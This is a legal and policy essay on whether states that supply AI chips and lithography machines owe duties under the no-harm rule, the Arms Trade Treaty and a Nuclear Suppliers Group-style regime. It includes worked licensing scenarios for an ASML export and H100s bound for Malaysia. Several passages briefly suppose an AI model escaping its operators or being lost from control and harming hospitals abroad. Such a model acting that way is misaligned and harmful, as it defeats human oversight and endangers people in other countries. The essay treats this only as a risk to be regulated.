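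It is less certain how far down the supply chain a government must look. The judges said that states should assess particularly significant projects, and that this may include their "possible downstream effects". This wording gives downstream effects as an example of what a project assessment might examine, and leaves room for general assessments that cover many activities at once. IISD's *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague*, an analysis from a sustainable development institute, reads it more strictly, as a requirement to count the emissions from burning the fuel, as the UK Supreme Court required for an English oil well in the *Finch* case. In Australia, a large coal and gas exporter, whether to count customers' emissions is often contentious when officials approve new projects, according to LSJ's *International ruling highlights Australia's climate obligations to Pacific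 neighbours*.

The passage on licences does not mention exports either. It says that a failure to act "may" be wrongful, so whether it is wrongful in a given case depends on what the state did. Foster, a law professor at the University of Auckland, nevertheless reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost to limit climate change, including acting on production and consumption (Foster 2025).

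The opinion makes it harder for chip-supplying states to argue that their licensing decisions are too far removed from any harm to matter. But the comparison with oil has an important weakness, because burning is the ordinary use of oil and every tonne adds to the damage, while most AI chips never contribute to a disaster and have ordinary uses such as translating documents and analysing medical scans. Scientists can also estimate each country's share of global emissions, but nobody can measure how much of the danger from AI comes from a particular shipment of chips. A claimant would therefore need evidence that the supplier should have foreseen a risk from the particular buyer or kind of sale.

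### Applying the rule to AI chips

Legal scholars have begun to apply the rule to AI, though mainly to the states that build or use it. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that international law applies to new technologies even if it does not name them, so states must exercise due diligence in designing, developing and deploying AI. They rely on both *Corfu Channel* and the no-harm rule. The *Corfu Channel* principle is useful because it protects other states' rights in general, not just their environment, and covers wrongdoing by private actors. One of their examples is foreign actors exploiting social media recommendation systems to spread falsehoods about an election. They propose precautions such as impact assessments, testing, continued human oversight and regulation.

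Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the *precautionary principle*, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also note that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, which they see as a reason to doubt that governments can contain it. But the need for computing power also suggests why its supply might matter.

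The argument for extending the duty to exporting states starts from their jurisdiction over the companies that make and sell the chips. Their governments know that training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips, and that such models could do great harm abroad. The Dutch and Japanese governments can hardly deny this after joining the Paris Call for AI safety and security, the November 2026 declaration that acknowledges such dangers. The possible harm is so severe that even a low probability of it calls for some care. The exporting states are also rich and already have officials who examine sensitive sales. They should therefore assess the foreseeable dangers of a sale and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

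### Harm that begins abroad

The exporting state's best reply is that it has no jurisdiction over the dangerous activity. If a laboratory abroad trains a model and loses control of it, the laboratory's own government was in the best position to intervene. The prevention articles support this reply because they cover only harm that arises from the physical consequences of an activity. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the articles cover stockpiling weapons because the weapons might explode by accident, but not because somebody might later use them in a war. A lithography machine is even further from harm than a stockpile, since several companies must make decisions before its output can hurt anyone.

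However, the ICJ has sometimes found a duty to prevent harm that people commit abroad. Serbia had a duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide in Bosnia because it had influence over the killers. But that duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the judges warned against applying their reasoning to every duty of prevention. The climate opinion helps a claimant more because it concerns customary law and covers licences for fossil fuel exploration, an early stage of production. It weakens the jurisdiction objection but does not defeat it. No international court has yet applied the no-harm rule to exports of dual-use goods.

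The objection does not apply if the chips stay in the supplier state. When an American cloud company rents processors in Virginia to a foreign developer, the training run takes place on US territory, and the US government owes other states the usual duty of due diligence. A supplier state's duty is therefore clearer for chips its companies keep than for chips they export.

The developer's independence is a weaker defence. *Trail Smelter* and the seabed opinion also concerned harm by private companies rather than by governments. Governments control dual-use goods partly because buyers may misuse them, so they cannot claim to be surprised by misuse. But the developer's choices do limit what a supplier state has to do. The seabed judges kept the sponsoring state's liability separate from the contractor's, and on the same reasoning an exporting state would answer for its own careless licensing,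 not for everything the developer did.

### Harm that has never happened

Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system with catastrophic results. The rule can still apply, because the International Court of Justice has stated that the duty also arises when harm is a risk but has not yet occurred. In their 2011 opinion, the seabed judges expected sponsoring states to take precautions even though no company had yet mined the deep ocean commercially.

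There must be some evidence of the risk, however. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Opponents of regulation find such fears fanciful. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a Californian safety bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". A survey of opinion is weak evidence for a particular licensing decision, but it is enough reason for a government to investigate the risk. The evidence is better for some dangers than for others. A licensing official can describe fairly precisely how a buyer might use a model to attack computer networks, but can say much less about how a future system might escape its operators.

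Disagreement between governments is a harder problem. The climate judges could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports they treated as the best available science. AI has no scientific body with comparable standing among governments. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI poses any threat of extinction, but argue that precaution is designed for this situation.

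It is also disputed whether international law requires precaution outside environmental protection. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, but acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The ICJ has since accepted the narrower point that precaution guides due diligence in preventing environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life, but that argument requires a supplier state to owe human rights duties to people in other countries. *Caution and Silence* points out that the ICJ's climate opinion refrained from deciding whether states owe such duties for climate harm abroad.

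On balance, the authorities give reasonable support to a duty to inquire. A government that knows of a plausible and very serious danger, controls the export and can investigate with modest effort should do so. A general duty to stop selling AI chips is much harder to defend while governments and scientists disagree so widely about the risk. Intermediate duties to attach conditions, monitor a buyer or refuse a particular sale would depend on the inquiry's findings.

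Compensation would be harder to obtain than a finding that the state had broken the rule. A state can breach its duty without causing damage, but it owes compensation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. For a chip supplier, this link may depend on whether the buyer could have found substitute chips. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that legal scholars have studied compensation for cross-border AI harm much less than prevention.

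### Licensing a lithography machine

Suppose ASML applies for a licence to export an EUV machine to a chip factory in a country with no rules on advanced AI. The factory makes phone processors but plans to use a quarter of its new capacity for AI chips. A local cloud company has ordered most of the AI chips and will rent them to a laboratory that intends to train a very large model and has published no plans for testing it. If the no-harm rule applies to exports as its supporters argue, what must the Dutch government do before it approves the export?

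The exporting state would need a law that lets officials examine the application, require information and punish false answers. Officials should ask ASML and the factory how many AI chips the machine will help to make and who has ordered them. When they learn of the laboratory, they should ask what it intends to train, how it will test the model and whether any local authority can stop an unsafe project. They should also consult people who understand AI, since an expert on lithography may know little about dangerous models.

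The assessment should cover the chips as well as the machine. A safety certificate for the laser would not cover the risk of a cyberattack by a model trained on the factory's chips. But officials could assess the common risks of advanced chipmaking once, in a general study, and then examine what is unusual about this buyer. The climate judges accepted general procedures of this kind for greenhouse gases.

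If the answers are worrying, the Netherlands should talk to the factory's government and any other state that appears to be in particular danger. As a condition of the licence, it might require the factory to report large orders for AI chips and sell those chips only to data centres that accept safety checks. It could also forbid the factory to resell or move the machine without permission. Because EUV machines need spare parts and regular servicing from ASML, the Dutch government keeps some influence after delivery. Due diligence continues as knowledge improves, so officials should review the conditions if the laboratory's plans change or researchers discover a new danger.

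They might have to refuse the licence if they found strong evidence of a grave danger that no licence condition could reduce, but they would not have to refuse merely because some future customer might misuse a chip. The prevention articles call for a fair balance between the states concerned, which includes the benefits of an activity, and this factory would also supply chips for phones, hospitals and universities.

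Due diligence also would not require the Netherlands to trace every processor for the life of the machine, predict a model's abilities before anyone has trained it, or send inspectors into a foreign data centre without its government's consent. If the factory's country had a competent regulator, Dutch officials could rely on it unless they had reason to think it was not doing its job.

If they made these inquiries, imposed sensible conditions and followed them up, the Netherlands would not owe compensation under the no-harm rule, even if the laboratory's model later shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. But it could be in breach before the machine made any chips if they approved the application without reading it.

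## The Arms Trade Treaty: assessing exports and preventing diversion

The no-harm rule may require a supplier state to inquire before it licenses a sale, but it gives officials no list of questions and no clear point at which they must refuse. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) provides both for conventional weapons. It came into force in December 2014, and 118 states had joined by August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference of the parties.

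### Weapons, parts and chips

Article 2 lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The treaty regulates their "transfer", which means export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. Article 3 extends the export rules to ammunition. Article 4 extends them to parts and components, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the listed weapons.

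AI chips are in none of these categories, even if an army buys them, and the treaty has no category for dual-use goods. Article 4 might cover a processor that an exporter ships in a kit for building missiles, but it does not cover a rack of H100s that a defence ministry uses to choose targets, because nobody can assemble a weapon from the rack.

The parties are unlikely to extend the treaty to chips. Sea drones are still outside it, and many governments have accepted its rule on parts but do not apply it. Only 53 parties regulate parts and components, according to Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Most of those belong to the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The August conference asked a working group to keep discussing the treaty's scope. Chips would need their own treaty, which could use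 this one as a model.

### Article 6: exports a state must refuse

Article 6 forbids some transfers whatever their benefits. A party may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or violate its obligations under other treaties. It must also refuse if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that someone would use the arms to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

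Some negotiators wanted this last ban to apply only if the exporter's purpose was to facilitate the crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the ban would then apply only if a government in effect admitted to that purpose, as Just Security's *Arms Transfers to Israel* (2024) recounts. The negotiators settled on knowledge but did not define it. The British government says the term means actual knowledge. Others include constructive knowledge, meaning what a government ought to have known.

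Even on the stricter reading, Article 6 has an advantage over the rule on complicity in Article 16 of the ILC Articles. Just Security argues that a state can violate Article 6 by approving the transfer, even if the crime never takes place.

### Article 7: weighing the risk

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess it. The state considers whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It also considers whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or a terrorist or organised crime offence under a treaty that the state has joined. The word "facilitate" covers weapons that are one or more steps away from the violation.

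Next, officials consider whether anything could reduce the risk, such as a programme agreed with the importing state. They then decide whether an "overriding risk" remains, and if it does, they must refuse the export. Even specialists at Control Arms got this order wrong, and had to correct a flowchart they had proposed for officials because it put the decision before the mitigation.

The treaty does not define "overriding" either. European Union rules instead require a government to refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" of a serious violation. The British government reads "overriding" as requiring governments to weigh the danger of a violation against the good the export may do for international peace. This reading has some support in the text, since Article 7 mentions arms that contribute to peace as well as arms that undermine it. But the reading lets a government approve a sale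 it knows is dangerous if it values the alliance behind the sale highly enough.

Article 7 is weakest after the licence has been granted. A party that learns something new "is encouraged to reassess the authorization", but the text does not require it to. Control Arms argues that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this provision.

### Article 11: diversion

Diversion is the movement of exported goods to a user or use that the exporting state did not authorise. Article 11 divides the work of preventing it among the states along the route. The exporting state assesses the risk before it issues a licence. It may examine the companies involved, demand certificates and assurances, or refuse the licence. Exporting, transit and importing states must share information where appropriate and feasible. Under Article 8, the importing state must also provide relevant information on request, which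 may include documents that identify the end user. A state party that detects a diversion must respond, for example by warning other governments, examining the shipment or opening an investigation.

These duties cover complete weapons but not their parts or ammunition. A chip treaty that copied Article 11 word for word might therefore regulate servers but leave out the processors inside them, which are easier to smuggle.

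### British parts for Israel's F-35s

On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 export licences for items that Israel might use in Gaza. The Foreign Secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. He had been advised that he could reach no other conclusion. But the government exempted parts for the F-35 combat aircraft unless it could identify them as going to Israel.

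The High Court's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) explains why parts bound for Israel were hard to separate from the rest. Britain is one of eight partners in the F-35 programme and the only supplier of many critical components. British firms send ejection seats, tail sections and other parts to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a shared pool of spares. Israel buys aircraft from the programme and draws on the pool. Officials generally could not tell who would receive a particular spare part. The Defence Secretary advised that suspending the exports would disrupt the whole programme and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO.

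Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exemption broke Articles 6 and 7, among other rules. In June 2025, the High Court refused it permission to bring the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld that refusal on 12 November in *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), the latest ruling in the case.

Neither court decided whether the exports complied with the Arms Trade Treaty. Parliament had not made the treaty part of domestic law, so the judges could interpret it only if a question of domestic law required them to. Al-Haq pointed to the government's published licensing criteria, which rule out any licence that would be inconsistent with the treaty. The judges replied that ministers had set the criteria aside for F-35 parts, as the statement introducing the criteria allowed. In *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, GLAN, whose lawyers supported Al-Haq, calls the result an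 accountability gap.

Al-Haq also complained that ministers had never assessed how grave the violations might be. The Court of Appeal held that they could rationally decide without doing so, because they could conclude that the need to supply the spares pool would outweigh any such risk. If that need outweighs the risk however grave it is, assessing the risk cannot change the decision. A government could make the same argument for exporting chips by declaring an ally's data centres vital to its security.

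The British controls had more effect on goods outside the F-35 programme. *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had suspended or refused more than 80 licences for items that Israeli forces could use in Gaza. *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* (Eichner, 2026) reports that parts for the F-35 supply chain were still largely exempt. The difference suggests that a risk test works better when officials can tell where the goods are going and the exporter is not tied to a shared programme.

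Dutch campaigners did better at first, when an appeal court in The Hague ordered the government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel because of the clear risk of violations. The government halted direct deliveries from a warehouse in the Netherlands but let parts continue to flow through the shared pool, headquartered in the United States. The Dutch Supreme Court later held that the appeal court had gone too far, because judges could order the government to assess the exports properly but could not make the export decision themselves.

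### How well states comply

The Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law* summarises an expert seminar in December 2025 that discussed the Dutch case, among others. The participants were researchers, lawyers and campaigners who spoke anonymously, so their findings are informed opinion and not an audit. They said that some states, notably the United Kingdom, now define "knowledge" and "overriding" more permissively than they did during the treaty negotiations. They also said that parties to the treaty were still transferring arms to Israel, Myanmar and the warring sides in Sudan.

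According to the Geneva Academy, France's arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the war in Yemen gave it no power to moderate their conduct. France has long justified arms exports by arguing that selling to a government gives the seller influence over it, and chip suppliers might use the same defence.

Compliance is easier to measure for the treaty's reporting duties. Parties must report their arms exports and imports every year by 31 May. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), only 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61 per cent, had arrived by late August 2026. States had withheld 30 per cent of the submitted reports from the public. A late report is much less serious than an unlawful shipment, but without reports outsiders cannot see what a government has approved.

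Participants in the Geneva seminar wanted an expert panel or peer review to examine how states apply the treaty. At present a government can raise a doubtful transfer at a meeting and get no answer. When Control Arms raised arms transfers to Sudan in 2026, the working group made no specific recommendation about them.

### The United States stays out

Of the five main chip suppliers, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are parties to the treaty. The United States signed it but told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to join. Taiwan does not take part. China is a party, so on paper it has accepted stricter international duties on arms exports than the United States has.

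Other states have joined the treaty without the United States, but its absence means their membership achieves less. The United States runs its own arms export controls and has no duties under Articles 6 and 7. F-35 parts that the Netherlands would not send directly to Israel could still reach it through the American-based pool. British ministers also exempted their F-35 parts partly because they feared losing American confidence, so a state outside the treaty influenced how a party applied its licensing rules.

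The absence of the United States would matter more for a chip treaty than it does for the Arms Trade Treaty. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could still regulate chipmaking tools and memory, but none of them could decide who receives Nvidia's finished processors.

Importing and transit states matter too. Malaysia and Singapore have signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it, so its duties on diversion do not bind them. Asia has a quarter of the world's states but only 9 per cent of the treaty's parties (Solmirano 2026, *Status of Participation*). Many data centres that import AI chips are in Asia.

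### An equivalent for AI chips

A chip treaty could keep the structure of Articles 6, 7 and 11 and repair some of their faults. No government has proposed the following terms, which adapt the arms treaty's tests:

1. A party must license exports of AI chips, and of servers containing them, above a set total processing performance. It must count related orders together so that buyers cannot avoid the threshold by splitting them.
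2. It must refuse if it knows, or would know after reasonable inquiry, that someone would use the chips to attack civilians, develop weapons of mass destruction or train a model that a treaty forbids.
3. For other exports, it must assess whether the chips could facilitate such acts, serious violations of human rights, or the training of a very capable model without adequate testing and control. The applicant must supply the facts.
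4. It must then consider conditions that would reduce the risk, and refuse if a clear risk of grave harm remains. The exporter's own trade and alliances do not count in favour of approval.
5. Exporting, transit and importing states must share shipping records and report missing chips.
6. The exporting state must review the licence every year and whenever it learns something important.

The second term settles the argument over constructive knowledge, and the fourth rules out the approach that British ministers took with the F-35. Both would make governments that want freedom to help their allies less willing to accept the treaty.

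### Ten thousand chips for a Malaysian data centre

Suppose the United States has joined such a treaty. An American company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence to send 10,000 H100s to a new data centre in Malaysia. The chips will travel from Taiwan through Singapore in 1,250 servers. The operator, a Malaysian firm founded the year before, will rent the chips to tenants, whom the application describes only as "commercial customers".

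Officials should first work out what the chips in the order could do. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A single tenant that rented the whole site for a month could therefore train a model above that threshold. If 200 tenants rented 50 chips each, each tenant would need about 16 years to reach it.

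The most important missing facts are who the tenants are and how many chips each will control. The exporter should obtain their names, their owners, the length of their contracts, a description of their planned work, and whether they may sublet the chips. It should check ownership carefully because a company on a restricted list can rent through a subsidiary. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a US rule, published in September 2025, that extended controls to firms at least half owned by listed parties. A treaty could use the same threshold, though officials would still have to look for people who control a firm through a smaller stake.

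Other questions concern diversion, since smugglers have already moved controlled chips to China. They include who owns the operator, who is paying for the order and whether the building is finished. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,250 of them need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. If the site has a 3-megawatt grid connection, most of the chips are probably going somewhere else. The bureau should ask the Malaysian authorities to confirm the answers and the Singaporean authorities to check that the shipment leaves for Malaysia.

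If the operator refuses to identify its tenants, the bureau should refuse the licence. The bureau does not have to prove that any tenant is dangerous, because the operator has withheld the facts required for the assessment. This rule is stricter than the arms treaty, which lists refusal as one way to prevent diversion but does not require it whenever information is missing. The F-35 case shows why the stricter rule is needed. The British exemption allowed parts to be exported when officials could not identify their final user.

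Suppose instead that the operator's disclosed customers are a bank, two universities, a film studio and several dozen small software firms, none of which will control more than 800 chips. The bureau could approve the order on the condition that the operator get permission before renting more than 2,000 chips to any one customer and its affiliates. The operator would also have to report new customers, ban subletting, keep records of large training runs and let inspectors match serial numbers to the servers. Because the exporter has little control over chips after delivery, the first licence might cover only 2,500 chips, with the rest to follow after an inspection.

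If the bureau knew that a tenant was a front for a biological weapons programme, the second term would forbid the export. If it only had good evidence that the tenant might be a front, it could ask the operator to exclude that customer. It would have to refuse the export if the operator did not agree, or if nobody could check that the customer had been excluded.

The hardest case is a lawful start-up that wants 8,000 chips to train a very capable model. It has no record of abuse and may produce something useful. Officials could require it to test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and show that staff can stop the training run. They should refuse the export if the start-up rejects these conditions or cannot meet them. But they would have to make a judgement about future technology, which arms licensing officers seldom have to do.

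### Judging a danger without a record

Arms licensing relies heavily on evidence of past conduct. Under European Union guidance, officials should examine a recipient's record of respecting humanitarian law, its stated intentions and its capacity to use the equipment lawfully. For the Gaza assessments, British officials collected reports from aid organisations and the media, and an independent group's log of military incidents. According to Just Security, English judges have interpreted "clear" risk as a concrete risk supported by evidence.

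This method would suit an application from an interior ministry that has used surveillance to persecute a minority. It would be much less useful for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the next model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. If "clear risk" required a pattern of similar disasters, officials could not refuse a licence on this ground until a disaster had already happened.

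Two of the three European questions are still useful. Officials can ask what a developer intends to train and whether it has the staff, security and testing methods to do so safely. Its record may also include smaller failures, such as stolen models or broken promises about testing. A government could require minimum safeguards based on the amount of computing power, without first estimating the probability of catastrophe. This would be cruder than an arms assessment, and some harmless projects would bear unnecessary costs.

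A chip treaty would also need a different definition of harm. Most of the harms in Article 7 are violations of law or criminal offences, and a laboratory might lose control of a model without committing either. The phrase "undermine peace and security" could perhaps cover such an accident, but officials would have little guidance on how to apply it. The treaty should therefore name the dangerous outcomes directly.

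Remote access is a more basic problem. The arms treaty's definition of transfer covers only activities involving goods or deals in goods. A tank has to cross a border before a foreign army can use it, but a developer in a third country can rent the Malaysian chips without moving them. Inspectors checking serial numbers would find every chip in place even if the operator had replaced all its approved tenants. US regulators have faced the same problem in their own rules on remote access.

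Article 10, on brokering, offers a partial answer. It requires parties to regulate people who arrange arms deals, and suggests that brokers register or obtain written authorisation. A chip treaty could treat cloud companies similarly, by requiring them to identify large customers and obtain approval before renting them enough computing power to train a very capable model. Malaysia would have to enforce these requirements on its own territory, so the treaty would need its consent as well as the suppliers'. The requirements should also apply to data centres in the United States that rent chips to foreign developers.

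## The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model for chipmaking tools

Officials who license nuclear equipment first ask whether international inspectors will be able to check how the buyer uses it. This is easier than estimating what a buyer will do with the goods, as licensing officials must under the Arms Trade Treaty. Governments built the nuclear system in stages, beginning with a treaty in 1970 and adding two informal groups of exporting states. It is a useful precedent for chipmaking tools because it covers the equipment that produces dangerous material as well as the material itself, and puts duties directly on the sellers.

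### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept *safeguards*, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they find in its plants to detect whether anyone has taken material for a bomb.

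Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party "undertakes not to provide" nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium or enriched uranium. A supplier that delivers a reactor without safeguards breaks this rule even if the buyer only generates electricity with it. Nobody has to prove that the supplier knew of a wrongful plan, as a claim of complicity requires, or that it failed to take reasonable care. The rule is a very clear example of enabler responsibility, and it exists because governments agreed to it in a treaty.

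The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". In 1971 a group of 15 actual and potential suppliers began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition and on export conditions that would keep competition between them fair. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, now has 39 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its list of material and equipment became known as the *trigger list* because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

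A March 2026 working paper by the committee, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out its conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert nuclear material to explosives, must accept safeguards, and must not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too. Each member declares that it will follow the common rules and applies them through its own export law, but the rules are not legally binding on members.

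Members have amended the list many times as technology changed. In 1994 they added detailed entries for enriching uranium with lasers, chemical exchange and other methods. In November 2025 they narrowed the entry for heavy water, which is now controlled only if it is for a nuclear reactor. A list of chipmaking tools would need similar updates, probably more often.

### India's test and the two lists

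In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven suppliers met in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. The new forum included France, a major exporter that did not belong to the Zangger Committee because it was then outside the NPT. The seven and others that joined them published export guidelines in 1978, and the forum became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 members, including every chokepoint state except Taiwan.

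The group was inactive from 1978 until 1991, when governments learned that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought industrial goods that were on no list and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. In 1992 the group therefore adopted a second list, for dual-use goods. The VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, gives gas centrifuges and reactor parts as examples from the trigger list, and certain valves, pumps and lasers as examples from the dual-use list. Under the group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023), members must also apply an end-use control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive programme.

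Chip suppliers could divide their goods in much the same way. EUV machines would go on the stricter list. The second list would hold etching and deposition tools, along with the mirrors, lasers and precision parts a country would need to build its own lithography machine. The parts matter because a ban on the finished machine gives a determined buyer a reason to shop for components, as Iraq's purchases show.

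The comparison with the trigger list is imperfect because a centrifuge designed for uranium has little other use, while an EUV machine prints advanced chips of every kind. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) reports an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips (those made with processes finer than 7 nanometres). The share may have grown since. Even so, a list of chipmaking tools would have to define them by what they can print, because their designers did not make them for dangerous AI.

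### Safeguards as a condition of sale

Until 1992 the group's common policy did not require a buyer to put its whole nuclear programme under inspection. A government could accept safeguards on a reactor it had bought abroad and keep inspectors out of a plant it had built itself. In 1992 the group made *full-scope safeguards* a condition of supply. A non-nuclear-weapon state must have an agreement in force with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities before a member sells it a trigger-list item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) retain an exception for sales that are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant that is under safeguards.

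Officials in different capitals should agree on whether a safeguards agreement is in force, because that is a question of fact. But a government may sign an agreement and cheat, as Iraq did, so since 1994 members have also had to satisfy themselves that a sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, though the group has an interest in appearing friendly to trade. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) note in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that developing states have criticised the group. In 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope condition.

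Applied to chips, the condition would let the Netherlands license an EUV machine only for a country that had opened its advanced chip factories to inspectors. It would have to cover all of those factories, because a government could otherwise make phone processors in an inspected factory and AI chips in another.

The nuclear guidelines also apply to sales between members. Most members import nuclear goods, and they must give the same assurances as outsiders. A chip group would badly need this rule because the main users of EUV machines are factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If the group exempted its own members, most of the machines would go uninspected.

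### Enrichment plants and EUV machines

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade if their operator rearranges them or feeds the product through again. Anyone who sells an enrichment plant therefore also sells much of the ability to make bomb material.

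Members of the group agreed to special restraint in such sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) require the buyer to be an NPT party in full compliance, to have effective export controls and not to be under IAEA scrutiny for a serious breach, among other criteria. The buyer should also have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or a regional equivalent. The supplier should seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should design the plant to make such enrichment as difficult as possible.

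The guidelines place particular emphasis on protecting know-how. A supplier should avoid handing over the technology for designing and making established types of centrifuge, and should deliver enrichment plants on terms that prevent the buyer from copying them. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from his work for a Dutch firm, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. ASML already keeps its manufacturing knowledge to itself for commercial reasons, so this part of the nuclear model would require little change from the company.

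An EUV machine, like an enrichment plant, can multiply the supply of what governments want to control. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine exposes 120 wafers an hour and runs for 80 per cent of the year, making about 840,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 20 exposures and yields 40 good chips the size of an H100, the machine does the EUV work for 42,000 wafers, or nearly 1.7 million chips, a year. The factory would need many other tools as well, but a government concerned about a smuggled crate of processors should be much more concerned about where such a machine goes.

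The resemblance is weaker for detecting misuse. An inspector who samples the gas in a centrifuge plant and finds uranium enriched to 60 per cent knows that the operator has broken a 20 per cent limit, but finding AI chips in a chip factory does not show how they will be used. The supplier could require the factory to report every chip above a threshold of total processing performance. This would prompt closer attention, but the threshold would not separate safe chips from dangerous ones as clearly as the enrichment level separates ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material.

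Belfield applies the nuclear comparison to a later stage of AI production, likening the training of a model to enrichment and chips to uranium. His version is better for detecting misuse, because a very large training run is closer to the danger than a wafer is. The comparison with lithography is more useful for deciding which exports to restrict.

### Resale, spare parts and servicing

A nuclear supplier keeps some rights over its goods after delivery. The buyer must promise to pass on trigger-list items only to recipients that give the same assurances. To pass on enrichment equipment, heavy water and several other sensitive items, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent. This rule also covers enrichment equipment that the buyer derives from what it bought, so a government cannot avoid it by exporting copies. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should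 work out other checks. If the buyer rejects them, it should let the supplier take the goods back.

The Dutch government could write similar terms into a licence for a lithography machine. Resale without permission would be hard to hide, because an EUV machine fills dozens of freight containers and needs specialists to install it. Copying is a more realistic worry for simpler tools.

The supplier of an EUV machine also has leverage that does not depend on the buyer's promises, because the machine needs the supplier's parts and servicing. The original designers of centrifuges had no such leverage. Iran enriched uranium for years with machines derived from the designs that Khan took, without help from the European company that had developed those designs.

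This leverage has limits. A buyer that expects to lose service can stockpile parts and train its own technicians. Withdrawing service would also reduce the supply of chips for cars and phones, including those of the supplier's allies, so a government would hesitate to do it over a minor breach. Withdrawal also works more slowly than refusing to deliver the machine.

Control over servicing requires legal powers as well as know-how. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security required American citizens and companies to get a licence for any activity supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved were not American. An American engineer who maintains a Dutch or Japanese tool there could fall under this rule. US allies generally had no equivalent in early 2025, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think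 tank CSIS.

### When one supplier refuses

The 1992 rules on dual-use goods include a *no-undercut rule*. When a member refuses an export, it notifies the others, and they may not approve the same transfer without first consulting it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the purpose is to let other members refuse the buyer too. Another member may still approve the sale after consulting, because the group does not decide on licences collectively.

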